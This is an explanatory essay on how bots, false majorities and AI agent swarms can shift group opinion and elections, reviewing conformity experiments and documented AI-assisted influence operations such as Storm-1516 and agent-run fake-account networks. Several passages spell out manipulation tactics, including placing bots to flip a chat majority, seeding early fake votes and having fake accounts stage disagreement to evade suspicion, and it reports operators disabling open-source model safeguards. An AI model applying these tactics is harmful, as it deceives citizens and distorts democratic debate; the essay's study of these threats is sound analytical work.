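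Researchers used a voting game with 2,520 people to test whether the pattern of ties between voters could favour one party. Players belonged to two equal parties and could see the voting intentions of only some of the others. They earned most if their own party won by a large enough margin, less if the other party did, and nothing if neither did. This gave them a reason to switch when their side seemed to be losing. As predicted, some patterns of ties favoured one party. Real voters usually have less reason to join the winning side, so the effect on an election would probably be smaller. When both parties used ties to their advantage, the group was more likely to end in deadlock.

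A small, well-placed committed minority can create the same bias. Suppose an operator adds two non-voting bots that support A to chat 3 in the balanced arrangement. A's supporters now appear to outnumber B's by three to two, so both of B's supporters switch and A wins 9 to 3. The same two bots would change nothing in chat 1, where A already has a majority.

An operator who arranges ties in this way needs to know which party each person supports and who sees whose messages, but doesn't need a persuasive argument. If there are no bots, every message can also be sincere and accurate. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong, and a voter who sees only one chat could not tell that the overall arrangement was lopsided. Someone with access to the whole network could detect it, but on most platforms only the company that decides what people see has that access.

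### Simple bots that helped a group

Placement can also help a group do what its members want. In 2017, Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis had 4,000 people play a colour-matching game in 230 networks with 20 positions each. A group succeeded only when every player's colour differed from those of their neighbours. Players could see only their immediate neighbours, so a group could get stuck with a conflict somewhere in the network even when each player's choice seemed sensible from what they could see.

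In most of the groups, bots filled three positions. They did not use language and had no information about the players, but some occasionally picked a colour at random. When bots with a small amount of randomness occupied central positions, the median time to solve the puzzle fell by 55.6%. Their random choices disturbed arrangements that were not working and led people, including those not connected to a bot, to try something new.

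This is one of the clearest experiments in which a few bots changed the outcome for a whole group of people, and the bots had almost no information about the group's members. But the players all wanted the same thing and earned money for achieving it. The bots helped them find a solution, which is much easier than getting people to accept a goal they oppose.

### Whether people pass on what an AI told them

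In the Facebook experiments, a message from the platform spread between people who knew each other. An AI system's arguments might spread the same way, but no published experiment appears to have tested this by persuading some people with AI and then measuring their friends' opinions.

Whether influence spreads could change who wins an election. In the earlier example of 1,000 voters, an AI system that reached only half of A's supporters produced 13 switches on average, but B needed 21 to win. If each person who switched led two others to switch, the ratio Jones and colleagues estimated for turnout in 2012, the total would be 39 and B would probably win.

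There are reasons to expect AI's influence to spread less than the Facebook reminder's did. Most people already approve of voting, and the reminder showed them that their friends had voted. A conversation with an AI system is usually private, so friends learn of it only if the user brings it up, and some of them may disagree. AI's advantage over human persuaders also seems to come from making many factual claims, and someone who repeats the argument to a friend will probably remember only a few. A single surprising claim might spread further, even if it is false, since information seems to spread more easily than behaviour.

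## Why an apparent majority changes minds

Influence that spreads through friends has to start with somebody who changes their mind, but an operator can also use AI accounts to make an opinion look more popular than it is, without first persuading anyone.

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why people follow a visible majority. Informational influence means treating other people's opinions as evidence. A visitor who sees everyone leave a station by the left-hand exit may conclude that the town centre is that way. Normative influence means wanting to fit in. A hungry dinner guest who sees everyone else waiting to eat may wait too, to avoid standing out.

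### Asch's line experiments

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether a majority could get people to reject an answer they could see was right. He showed a small group a line and asked each member to say aloud which of three other lines was the same length. Only one member was a real participant. The others worked for Asch, and in certain rounds they all gave the same wrong answer, with most of them speaking before the participant.

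People who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake. Participants facing the majority gave the wrong answer in about a third of these rounds, according to the summary in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026). About three-quarters of participants went along with the majority at least once. The effect peaked with only three opponents, and it weakened when even one other person sided with the participant.

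Both kinds of influence seem to have played a part. Participants went along much less often when they could write their answers privately, which suggests that many didn't want to stand out. But some told Asch afterwards that they had begun to doubt their own eyesight.

An operator can easily post as three people on an internet forum, but it is harder to stop a real member from speaking up in support of the target, and even one ally weakens the majority's effect.

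### Changing what people think others believe

A false majority can change what people say and do even if it doesn't change what they believe. Suppose 100 residents are deciding whether to close a street to cars. Forty are in favour and 60 are against, but half of the opponents will support the plan in public if most of their neighbours seem to want it. An operator fills the residents' online group with AI accounts that praise the plan. At the next meeting, the residents vote 70 to 30 in favour by a show of hands. In a secret ballot, they would still reject the plan by 60 to 40, because nobody's opinion has changed.

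A secret ballot doesn't remove the problem completely. Some people vote for whichever acceptable candidate seems able to win, and others stay home if they think their side has already lost. A false impression of what others want could change either decision.

A false impression of a majority can also become partly true if people who disagree stay silent. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) describes a theory in which people who think they are in the minority become less willing to speak. Their opinion then looks even rarer, so more of them fall silent.

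The reverse may have happened in Venezuela. After Twitter closed accounts that had made President Nicolás Maduro look more popular, tweets mentioning him rose by an estimated 33%, and critical ones rose more. Likes for opposition leaders' tweets rose by an estimated 21% compared with those for government leaders. The change fits the idea that Maduro's critics had been holding back, but other events may explain part of it, since this was not a randomised experiment.

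Simulations suggest that a few bots could start a spiral of silence. In a 2019 simulation, people in a network decided whether to speak according to which opinion seemed more common around them. When the population was highly polarised, bots making up only 2% to 4% of the network could reverse the apparent majority in two out of three cases, depending on their positions and on how densely people were connected. That is far below the 25% that Centola and colleagues found in the naming game. One likely reason is that its players had to speak in every round, whereas the bots' opponents in the simulation could fall silent, leaving fewer people to outnumber.

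Bots may not need much contact with people. In *The strength of weak bots*, Keijzer and Mäs used another simulation to explain why content from bots can spread quickly even though bots reach few users directly. They concluded that a weak direct effect can help a bot, because the people it influences stay close enough to their friends' opinions to keep influencing those friends.

*Why do Opinions and Actions Diverge?* (2025) models opinions and actions separately. In one simulation with a committed minority of 20%, most people adopted the new behaviour while their opinions stayed largely the same. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports a similar gap among AI agents. In each group, 80% of the agents privately opposed a policy, yet the measured rate of conformity was between 55% and 65%, whether the group had 10 members or 40. But the agents were instructed to share their thoughts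 "while fitting in", so this result is weak evidence about people.

### Why one early signal can change the result

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts created a music website, often called the Music Lab, to study how popularity grows. Across two experiments, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs, while others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song.

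The researchers divided this second group at random among eight "worlds". Each world had its own download counts, which all started at zero, so the researchers could compare eight outcomes from the same starting point. In every world, the popular songs were more popular, and the unpopular ones less popular, than among people who couldn't see the counts. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between groups of people who chose independently. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

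Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed songs in order of popularity. Part of that increase may have come from the order itself, since people are more likely to try whatever is at the top of a list.

The Music Lab showed people true download counts. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), tested the effect of fake votes. They worked with a news site that, according to MIT News, resembled Reddit. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive a fake up-vote, a fake down-vote or no fake vote.

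The fake up-vote made further up-votes 32% more likely and raised the average final rating by 25%. On this site, at least, the fake down-vote had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected it.

Nobody had to know who the readers were or tailor the fake vote to them. But the 25% is an average over thousands of comments, so a fake vote would not reliably make one particular comment succeed.

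A simple model shows why an early signal can be powerful but unreliable. Suppose two equally good songs have one download each, and each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of all downloads so far. An operator adds one fake download to song A. The next listener now has a two-in-three chance of picking A, and each choice changes the odds for the next listener. In the long run, A has a 75% chance of finishing ahead. If the operator adds the fake download only after each song has 50 downloads, that chance is 54%.

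Nine fake downloads at the start would raise A's chance to 99.9%, so in this model an operator with enough accounts can quite reliably get the result it wants. But real listeners also care about quality. In *Leading the Herd astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the displayed popularity ranking of songs in an online market with 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered, so the ranking as a whole did not stay reversed.

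These results suggest that an operator's false popularity would work best early on, and on options of middling quality. Salganik and colleagues also point out that learning more about the songs or the listeners could not have removed the unpredictability, since the eight worlds began with the same songs and similar people and still ended differently. More data about individuals would therefore not let an operator reliably predict the outcome. Both experiments involved low-stakes choices about songs and comments, and neither shows that popularity can change a firm political belief.

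### The argument about AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI could create false majorities on a much larger scale. In their account, an operator runs many AI agents that keep separate identities, coordinate with one another and vary what they write. The agents join different communities, post the same message in each community's style and like the posts that support it. People then see what looks like independent agreement, even across political divides. The researchers call this a synthetic consensus. They expect people to adjust their opinions to it and repeat the message, which would make the false majority partly real.

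Some steps in this argument have good evidence behind them, and others are predictions.

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| People take AI-written text for human writing | Demonstrated. Schroeder and colleagues cite research in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by people |
| AI arguments change opinions | Demonstrated in experiments on one person at a time |
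| People follow what looks popular | Demonstrated for simple judgments, songs and comments, but less clearly for political beliefs |
| One operator can run thousands of convincing accounts that adapt to each community | Partly demonstrated. The separate abilities exist, but Schroeder and colleagues describe the full combination as something an operator could do |
| People mistake the accounts for an independent majority and change their political opinions | Forecast |
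| The change is large enough to damage democracy | Forecast |

Schroeder and colleagues call the routes from swarms to harm "conditional claims", which depend on how platforms reward attention and how well they check accounts. They also mention trends that could reduce the harm, such as people moving to smaller communities and relying more on verified news outlets.

Their premise that citizens update their opinions "according to peer norms more than evidence" seems too strong. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, even though no majority was present. People seem to respond to both peers and evidence, and nobody has shown that peers generally matter more in politics.

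Schroeder and colleagues also discuss the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI could overcome the limits of an operation run by people, such as its cost and slow pace. But cheaper writing alone would not have put those posts in front of the other 99% of users.

### How much ten opinions are worth

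Schroeder and colleagues warn that people may overestimate how much they can learn from a synthetic consensus. For example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new bus route has reduced traffic. Ten people then post that it has, and the reader knows from experience that people like them are right about such things 60% of the time.

Each independent post multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Ten multiply them by 1.5^10, or about 58, so the reader should be 98% confident. But if one person wrote all ten posts, the reader has heard only one opinion and should be 60% confident. If they came from an operator who would have posted the same thing whether or not it was true, the posts provide no evidence, and the reader should stay at 50%.

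The reader usually can't be sure which is the case. Suppose they think there is a 99% chance that the ten are independent and a 1% chance that they all belong to such an operator.

| What the reader believes about the posts | Reasonable confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| Ten independent people agree | 98% |
| One person wrote all ten | 60% |
| An operator would have posted them anyway | 50% |
| Ten agree, with a 1% chance of an operator | 61% |
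| Eight agree and two disagree, with a 1% chance of an operator who arranged that split | 86% |

Ten unanimous posts lose most of their value as evidence if the reader thinks there is even a 1% chance that one operator controls all the accounts. Ten independent people who are each right 60% of the time will all agree on a true claim only about 0.6% of the time, whereas one operator's accounts always agree, so unanimity is a sign that the posts may not be independent.

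A careful operator would let a few accounts disagree. Without any suspicion, eight posts on one side and two on the other justify 92% confidence, and the same 1% suspicion lowers this only to 86%, because real people often split this way. Older bots that copied one message word for word could not fake disagreement, but AI agents can easily argue both sides.

The same reasoning applies to sincere people. Ten neighbours who all read the same newspaper article are not ten independent sources. People who count how many others hold an opinion, without asking where each of them got it, will be overconfident with or without AI.

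### Discussions with several AI agents

Song and colleagues tested whether several AI agents are more persuasive than one agent making the same arguments. They had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents, which the participants knew were AI.

Participants who disagreed with three agents shifted their opinions an average of 0.51 points toward the agents' side on a six-point scale. Those who disagreed with a single agent shifted 0.16 points away from its side. Five agents had no detectable advantage over one. With only about 30 people in each group, these estimates are rough, and the difference between one agent and three was clear on only one of the two topics.

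Participants felt more pressure to agree when there were more agents, and one participant compared the five agents to "a high school clique". But participants did not report learning more from five agents than from one, which is reasonable because agents that run on the same system are closer to one source than to five. It was less reasonable for them to want to fit in with agents they knew were not human.

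In a larger experiment, presented in April 2026, Lee and Lee had 127 people in Britain and the United States join group chats with three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each person discussed a question of fact, such as whether koalas are bears, and one of values, such as whether restaurant customers must always tip. Participants gave their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 before the discussion and after each of its four rounds.

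Participants knew that they were talking with AI agents and that they might find themselves in a majority or a minority. Many still wondered whether the agents were independent or copies of one another. In fact, the researchers had assigned each agent its position.

In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the minority condition, one agent opposed the participant and two agreed with them. The shifting-minority condition started the same way, but one ally changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth. The table gives average changes over the four rounds, calculated from the researchers' statistical model.

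| Condition | Factual questions: change in either direction | Factual questions: net change toward the opposing side | Value questions: change in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 31 points | 12 points | 11 points |
| Minority | 24 points | 13 points | 11 points |
| Shifting minority | 18 points | 3 points | 11 points |

On factual questions, a unanimous majority made people change their answers the most, but not always toward the majority's answer. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports that of the 41 people in this condition, ten moved consistently toward the agents, seven moved consistently away from them, and 24 did some of each.

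Three opponents therefore produced no larger net shift than one. Lee and Lee describe the majority's net effect as close to zero, which is hard to reconcile with the 12 points their model implies. Even those 12 points may overstate the agents' influence, because every group had an opposing agent and people who start with a strong guess about koalas may move toward the middle even without opposition.

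The arrangement of the agents made no detectable difference on questions of values, which are closer to most political disputes. People also trusted the agents less in the majority condition than in the minority condition, and some found the agents' agreement suspicious. One participant thought it looked "coordinated or scripted" and asked why nobody had raised a counterpoint.

### Why people may not follow

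These experiments support one objection to the argument about swarms, that people discount voices they believe to be artificial. But an operator can avoid that discount by hiding that the accounts are artificial, so experiments with openly artificial agents may underestimate a covert swarm's influence. General suspicion is not a complete defence, because readers who suspect everyone will learn almost nothing from sincere people. Schroeder and colleagues point out that people may mistake real users for bots, and that some operators may even welcome exposure because it spreads confusion.

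People also belong to several groups at once, so somebody who feels outnumbered on a forum may be in the majority at home or at work. *Bringing Reference Groups Back* (Wang, 2014) added such groups to a simulation of the spiral of silence and found that a spiral was no longer guaranteed. Whether a spiral lasted depended on how strong the mass media were compared with people's own groups. In another simulation, Cabrera and colleagues found that a network divided into many small communities gave minority opinions more "safe spaces", while more connections between communities made a network-wide spiral more likely.

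An operator would therefore need a false majority in many communities rather than one. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to attempt this, but it takes more accounts, and each small group has members who know one another and may notice a stranger.

A majority also has less influence on people who don't identify with it. A Labour supporter who sees a thousand Conservatives agree with one another has little reason to join them. Muchnik and colleagues found that herding on the news site varied with the topic and with whether the opinions came from friends or enemies. Too much pressure may backfire. Song and colleagues found that five opposing agents did no better than three. They suggest that participants felt the group threatened their freedom to choose, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

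To overcome this resistance, the accounts would have to pass as members of the group they are trying to influence. Their operator would need to know how the group talks, whom it trusts and what it complains about. AI agents can learn much of this from public posts, without a profile of any member.

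## What influence campaigns using AI have achieved

Most of the evidence that false majorities work comes from experiments and simulations, but operators have used AI in real campaigns for several years. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. These cases can help test whether groups are easy to influence in practice, if it is clear what each report measured.

A campaign's output is what it produces, such as posts, articles or fake accounts. Its reach is the number of people who see it, and its engagement is how often they like, share or reply to it. Its effect is the change in what people think, do or talk about. A network can publish 10,000 posts that almost nobody sees, and even a post seen by a million people may convince none of them. Investigators usually know most about output, because they can count it. To measure an effect, they also have to estimate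 what would have happened without the campaign.

### The Russian operation of 2016

The best-known study of a real influence campaign's effect is about one that came before modern AI. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. For the study, published in 2023, Gregory Eady and colleagues surveyed a group of Americans more than once during the 2016 presidential campaign and used the respondents' Twitter accounts to work out which Russian posts could have appeared in their feeds.

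Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in people's attitudes or votes. As Schroeder and colleagues point out, about 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. The exposure was also concentrated among people who strongly identified as Republicans, many of whom had probably already decided how to vote. Posts from American politicians and news outlets far outnumbered the Russian ones.

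This is evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one, which could matter in a very close election. The study also covered only Twitter and did not test whether the accounts changed what people talked about.

### What AI has done to output

AI has helped influence campaigns publish more. In December 2023, BBC journalists and Clemson University researchers exposed DCWeekly.org as part of a Russian-backed propaganda network. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI had helped the site's operators by examining nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the operators began using it. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the site doubled its output and its articles remained as persuasive as before.

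Other researchers have also found that AI has increased the quantity of campaign content more than its quality. In the cases Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) studied in *Cheap Tricks*, AI helped campaigns produce content faster and on a larger scale, but they call the result "AI slop" in their subtitle. They recall that many experts had expected AI to produce more sophisticated campaigns.

Doubling the number of articles cuts the cost of each one, but it doesn't double the number of readers.

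### How Storm-1516 changed the conversation

Some of the Clemson researchers have also measured a campaign's effect on a whole group by studying Storm-1516, a Russian network that has spread invented stories in the West since 2023. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), the network probably includes former employees of the organisation behind the 2016 operation.

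*Measuring the Impact of State-Sponsored Narrative Laundering* appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and two of the researchers, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, explained the study in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). In narrative laundering, an operator invents a story and places it online. Influencers who work with the operator then introduce it to communities likely to believe it. If the plan succeeds, real people start to repeat the story without knowing where it came from.

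The researchers followed 11 stories about supposed extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife, including a yacht, a villa in Egypt and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Each story contained a word that people had almost never used in connection with Zelenskyy. Before the yacht story, for example, almost no posts about him on X contained the word "yacht", so the researchers could attribute almost all later posts about him that contained it to the story. This method required only counting posts, but they also read a large sample to check that the counts were not misleading.

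On average, a story made up about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy on X in the week after it appeared. Linvill said any marketing company would be proud of that share.

The 8% includes posts by people who rejected the Cartier story, since a post debunking it also contains the word "Cartier". The figure also doesn't show that the stories replaced other topics. If people normally wrote 100,000 posts a week about Zelenskyy, an extra 8,700 about a yacht would make up 8% of the new total even if nobody wrote any less about the war. The researchers also chose stories that were already well documented, which were probably more successful than most.

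### Why a change of topic can matter

Linvill argues that Storm-1516 is trying to change what people talk about, which he says can sometimes be just as powerful as changing their minds. In his words, it is "not trying to change what anybody thinks". One reason this can work is that politicians may treat the conversation on X as a sign of what the public believes. A senator who sees thousands of posts about Ukrainian corruption may conclude that voters have turned against sending aid, even if their opinions haven't changed.

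Politicians can also pass on the stories themselves. Meduza reports that JD Vance, the American vice president, repeated one of Storm-1516's stories.

A change of topic could also affect voters. Someone may believe both that Ukraine deserves help and that its government has a problem with corruption. After a week of posts about yachts, the second belief may come to mind first when a pollster asks about aid. Their answer could change even though both beliefs stayed the same.

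These later steps are plausible, but the study measured only the conversation, not whether politicians misread public opinion or voters answered polls differently.

Even so, this is the clearest case so far of a real campaign changing a group-level outcome without needing to change each person much. Someone who jokes about the First Lady's jewellery adds to the conversation even if they don't believe the story. Storm-1516 also didn't need a profile of each user, but it did need to know which communities would welcome the story and which influencers they followed.

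AI's part in this result is uncertain. NewsGuard (2026), a company that tracks misinformation, reports that Storm-1516 uses AI personas, forged documents and fake news sites. But counting the word "yacht" can't show whether the story would have spread less if people had made all the material without AI. People also used influencers to give stories an audience long before modern AI.

The distinctive words also made these stories unusually easy to trace. A campaign that promotes a complaint people already make, such as that electricity costs too much, would have no such words to trace.

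### Fake journalists and a fake think tank

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian campaign and an Iranian one that hid behind invented journalists and an apparently independent research centre. OpenAI rated both on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020. Nimmo now investigates such operations at OpenAI. A campaign in Category 1 stays within one community on one platform. In Category 4 it spreads from social media to the mainstream press, in Category 5 prominent people amplify it, and in Category 6 it leads to a change in policy or a call for violence.

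OpenAI placed the Russian campaign in Category 5, the highest rating it has given. Few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rate above Category 1 or 2, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026).

The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America, through an invented manager called Mia Clark. Its local employees apparently did not know they worked for Russians. They did most of the centre's research themselves, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, but also to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

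One of their tricks shows how little a campaign may need to know about its audience. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes how the operators claimed to have emailed schools in Peru while posing as an education authority in Lima. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles associate with wartime massacres. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The operators had to know about a historical grievance between Poles and Ukrainians, but they didn't need to know anything about individual readers.

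In Bolivia, an influence campaign released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial. Johnson treats such denials as a sign that a story has become too big to ignore. A denial suggests that a story spread widely, but it doesn't show how many people believed it, and a prompt denial may have reduced that number.

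The operators' own claims are even weaker evidence. OpenAI found that operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, probably to impress their superiors.

The Iranian campaign's operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of the articles, and one outlet had a potential audience of nearly two million Facebook followers. Johnson reports that the stories often drew few comments or reactions. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew little more engagement. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2.

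This difference fits a pattern across OpenAI's 30 cases, in which operations that got their material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. The Iranian operators could reach large audiences without knowing anything about individual readers, but they first had to persuade a small number of editors. AI seems to have helped with this. Linvill told NPR that it made the writing feel authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. OpenAI concluded that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

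The Iranian campaign also avoided public exposure for a long time. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the campaign's earliest article identified by OpenAI appeared in July 2025, 15 months before OpenAI's report.

Other campaigns have failed to spread. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that generated comments and images blaming data centres for rising electricity prices. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity, and PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026) calls the result "basically nothing". Many Americans were already concerned about data centres, but this was not enough to make the material spread.

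### Campaigns run by AI agents

The campaigns closest to the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues warn about came to light in September 2026. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, *The New York Times*, 2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents for every stage of a campaign. With very little human help, hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics and coordinated their messages. The agents ran on Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and in most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards.

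The newspaper described the campaigns as crude. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarises the investigation's findings on one of them, run by IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said it bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them to AI agents, but only about 1,000 worked. The agents commented on posts to increase engagement, and Sellek said they were not very successful. He also said the project was defensive research rather than an influence campaign, which gives him a reason to play down its effects.

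Losing nine accounts in ten makes each working account ten times as expensive. The remaining thousand could fill the comments under a single post but would be a tiny share of a national debate. According to the investigation, IntelEye's agents also posted both for and against Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Posting on both sides may make a debate angrier, but it is a poor way to change the average opinion.

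These campaigns show that AI agents can now do most of the work of running a network of fake accounts, but they don't yet show that such a network can win over a community. The campaigns could become more effective as the technology improves, because agents can learn which accounts survive and which posts attract attention. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and security at Georgetown University, expects them to become more common and notes that agents can blend in with human users.

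### The 2026 American midterms

The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 were an obvious target for foreign operators. In October, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cited people familiar with American intelligence who said that all three countries were active online and that Russia was the most aggressive. Officials feared that operators would use AI to plan campaigns and choose audiences, but it was unclear whether they were already doing so against the midterms.

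An influence campaign can also reach a large audience without running thousands of accounts if AI assistants repeat its claims. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Somebody who would ignore an anonymous account might trust the same claim from a familiar assistant.

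Warren and Linvill's interview also covered X's removal of a network of 200,000 accounts. That network was far larger than IntelEye's, but the number of accounts doesn't show how many people saw the posts, whether AI wrote them or whether they had any effect.

A month after the midterms, no public study appears to have measured whether the Talarico video, or any other AI-assisted campaign, changed votes.

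### What investigators have measured

The table shows what investigators have reported about each of the main campaigns.

| Campaign | Output | Reach | Engagement | Change in opinion | Change in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-1516's stories about Zelenskyy | Yes | No | Partly, through the number of posts | No | Yes |
| Russia's fake think tank | Partly | Partly, through press coverage | Partly, through denials and fact-checks | No | No |
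| Iran's fake journalists | Yes | Partly, through the size of outlets | Yes | No | No |
| China's data-centre campaign | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| IntelEye's AI agents | Yes | No | Only the company's own account | No | No |

None of these investigations measured a change in opinion, and only the Clemson study measured a change in conversation. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), Renée DiResta, who has studied propaganda for many years, describes Iranian propagandists who used Anthropic's assistant Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. She judges that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether these campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question.

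In experiments, AI reliably changes the opinions of volunteers who spend several minutes talking with it, but most of the campaigns had trouble getting anyone's attention. The more successful ones reached people through influencers or news outlets that already had an audience, so an operator's existing contacts may matter more than its choice of AI model.

### The campaigns missing from the record

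Known campaigns may not be typical. Many failed campaigns never become public because nobody notices them or journalists see no reason to write about them. If the record contains too few failures, influence will look easier than it is.

The record also leaves out campaigns that nobody has detected. Some of these may have worked because nobody recognised them as campaigns. If so, the record makes influence look harder than it is.

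The two omissions can produce very different records from the same facts. Suppose operators run 200 campaigns and 20 succeed, a true success rate of 10%.

| How investigators find campaigns | Successes found | Failures found | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful campaigns attract attention, so investigators find 60% of them but only 20% of failures | 12 | 36 | 25% |
| Successful campaigns hide better, so investigators find only 10% of them but 40% of failures | 2 | 72 | About 3% |

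Which case is closer to reality probably depends on the kind of campaign. A fake recording about La Paz's water supply attracts attention if it works, because the government has to respond, while a network that slowly makes an opinion look popular gives nobody a similar reason to investigate.

An AI company can find some failed campaigns that journalists would miss, because it can see how operators use its models even if nobody reads the output. This may be why OpenAI's list contains so many campaigns with low ratings. But the company can't see campaigns that use other models. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that the company had exposed a year earlier. The operators had returned and were also using other companies' AI tools to make videos. Operators who run open-source models on their own computers, as some of the agent-run campaigns could, would leave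 no record with any AI company.

People can also see influence campaigns that aren't there. In October 2026, after Ukrainian drones struck data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex, people widely shared posts claiming that Russian-run accounts had suddenly gone quiet in Western political communities. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* tested the claim. Accounts in communities around the German party AfD published 40,365 posts on the Sunday after the strikes began, 4% fewer than the 42,040 published a week earlier. The Sunday total in those communities had recently risen or fallen by as much as 38%. The most cited chart measured traffic from web crawlers, not social media accounts.

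The record is especially weak evidence about detection, because it includes only campaigns that somebody found and can't show how many were missed. To estimate the share that investigators catch, researchers would need to run harmless test campaigns and see how many the platforms found, or compare the lists of several investigators who had searched independently. If two good searches turned up mostly different campaigns, there would probably be many more that neither had found.

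## Why a shift in a whole group is hard to measure

Investigators have rarely measured whether an influence campaign changed anyone's opinion, partly because a shift that could decide a close vote may still be too small for an ordinary study to detect.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether talking with an AI system raises support for a policy that half the public favours. They randomly divide volunteers into two groups, called arms, and only one arm talks with the system. Even if the system has no effect, support in the two arms will differ a little by chance, so the researchers need enough people to tell a real effect from a chance difference.

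Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, gave a rule of thumb for how many. For a yes-or-no question it is

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of people in each arm, p is the share who say yes, and d is the size of the effect. With n people in each arm, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't.

The 16 comes from those two percentages. According to Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists*, the false-alarm limit contributes 1.96 and the 80% chance of success contributes 0.84. These add up to 2.8, so the effect has to be 2.8 times the typical chance difference between the arms. Twice the square of 2.8 is about 16.

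When p is 0.5, detecting a 10-point effect requires 16 × 0.25 / 0.1², or 400 people per arm. A more exact calculation in *Sample Size & Power* gives 388. Detecting a 1-point effect requires 40,000 people per arm, because an effect one-tenth as large requires a hundred times as many people.

Experiments on AI persuasion have often had an easier task than opinion polls because the shifts they measured were large. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI moved attitudes by 10 points or more, and a few hundred people per arm could be enough to detect a shift of that size. By the same rule, two polls of 1,000 people each can reliably detect a change of about six points between them, but a two-point change would usually be indistinguishable from sampling error.

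For an average rather than a percentage, the rule uses the square of the standard deviation in place of p(1 − p). Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* that leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small takes about 4,400 people per arm. The study had more than 35,000 participants, but it also had Meta as a partner, according to Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being*.

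### Randomising whole communities

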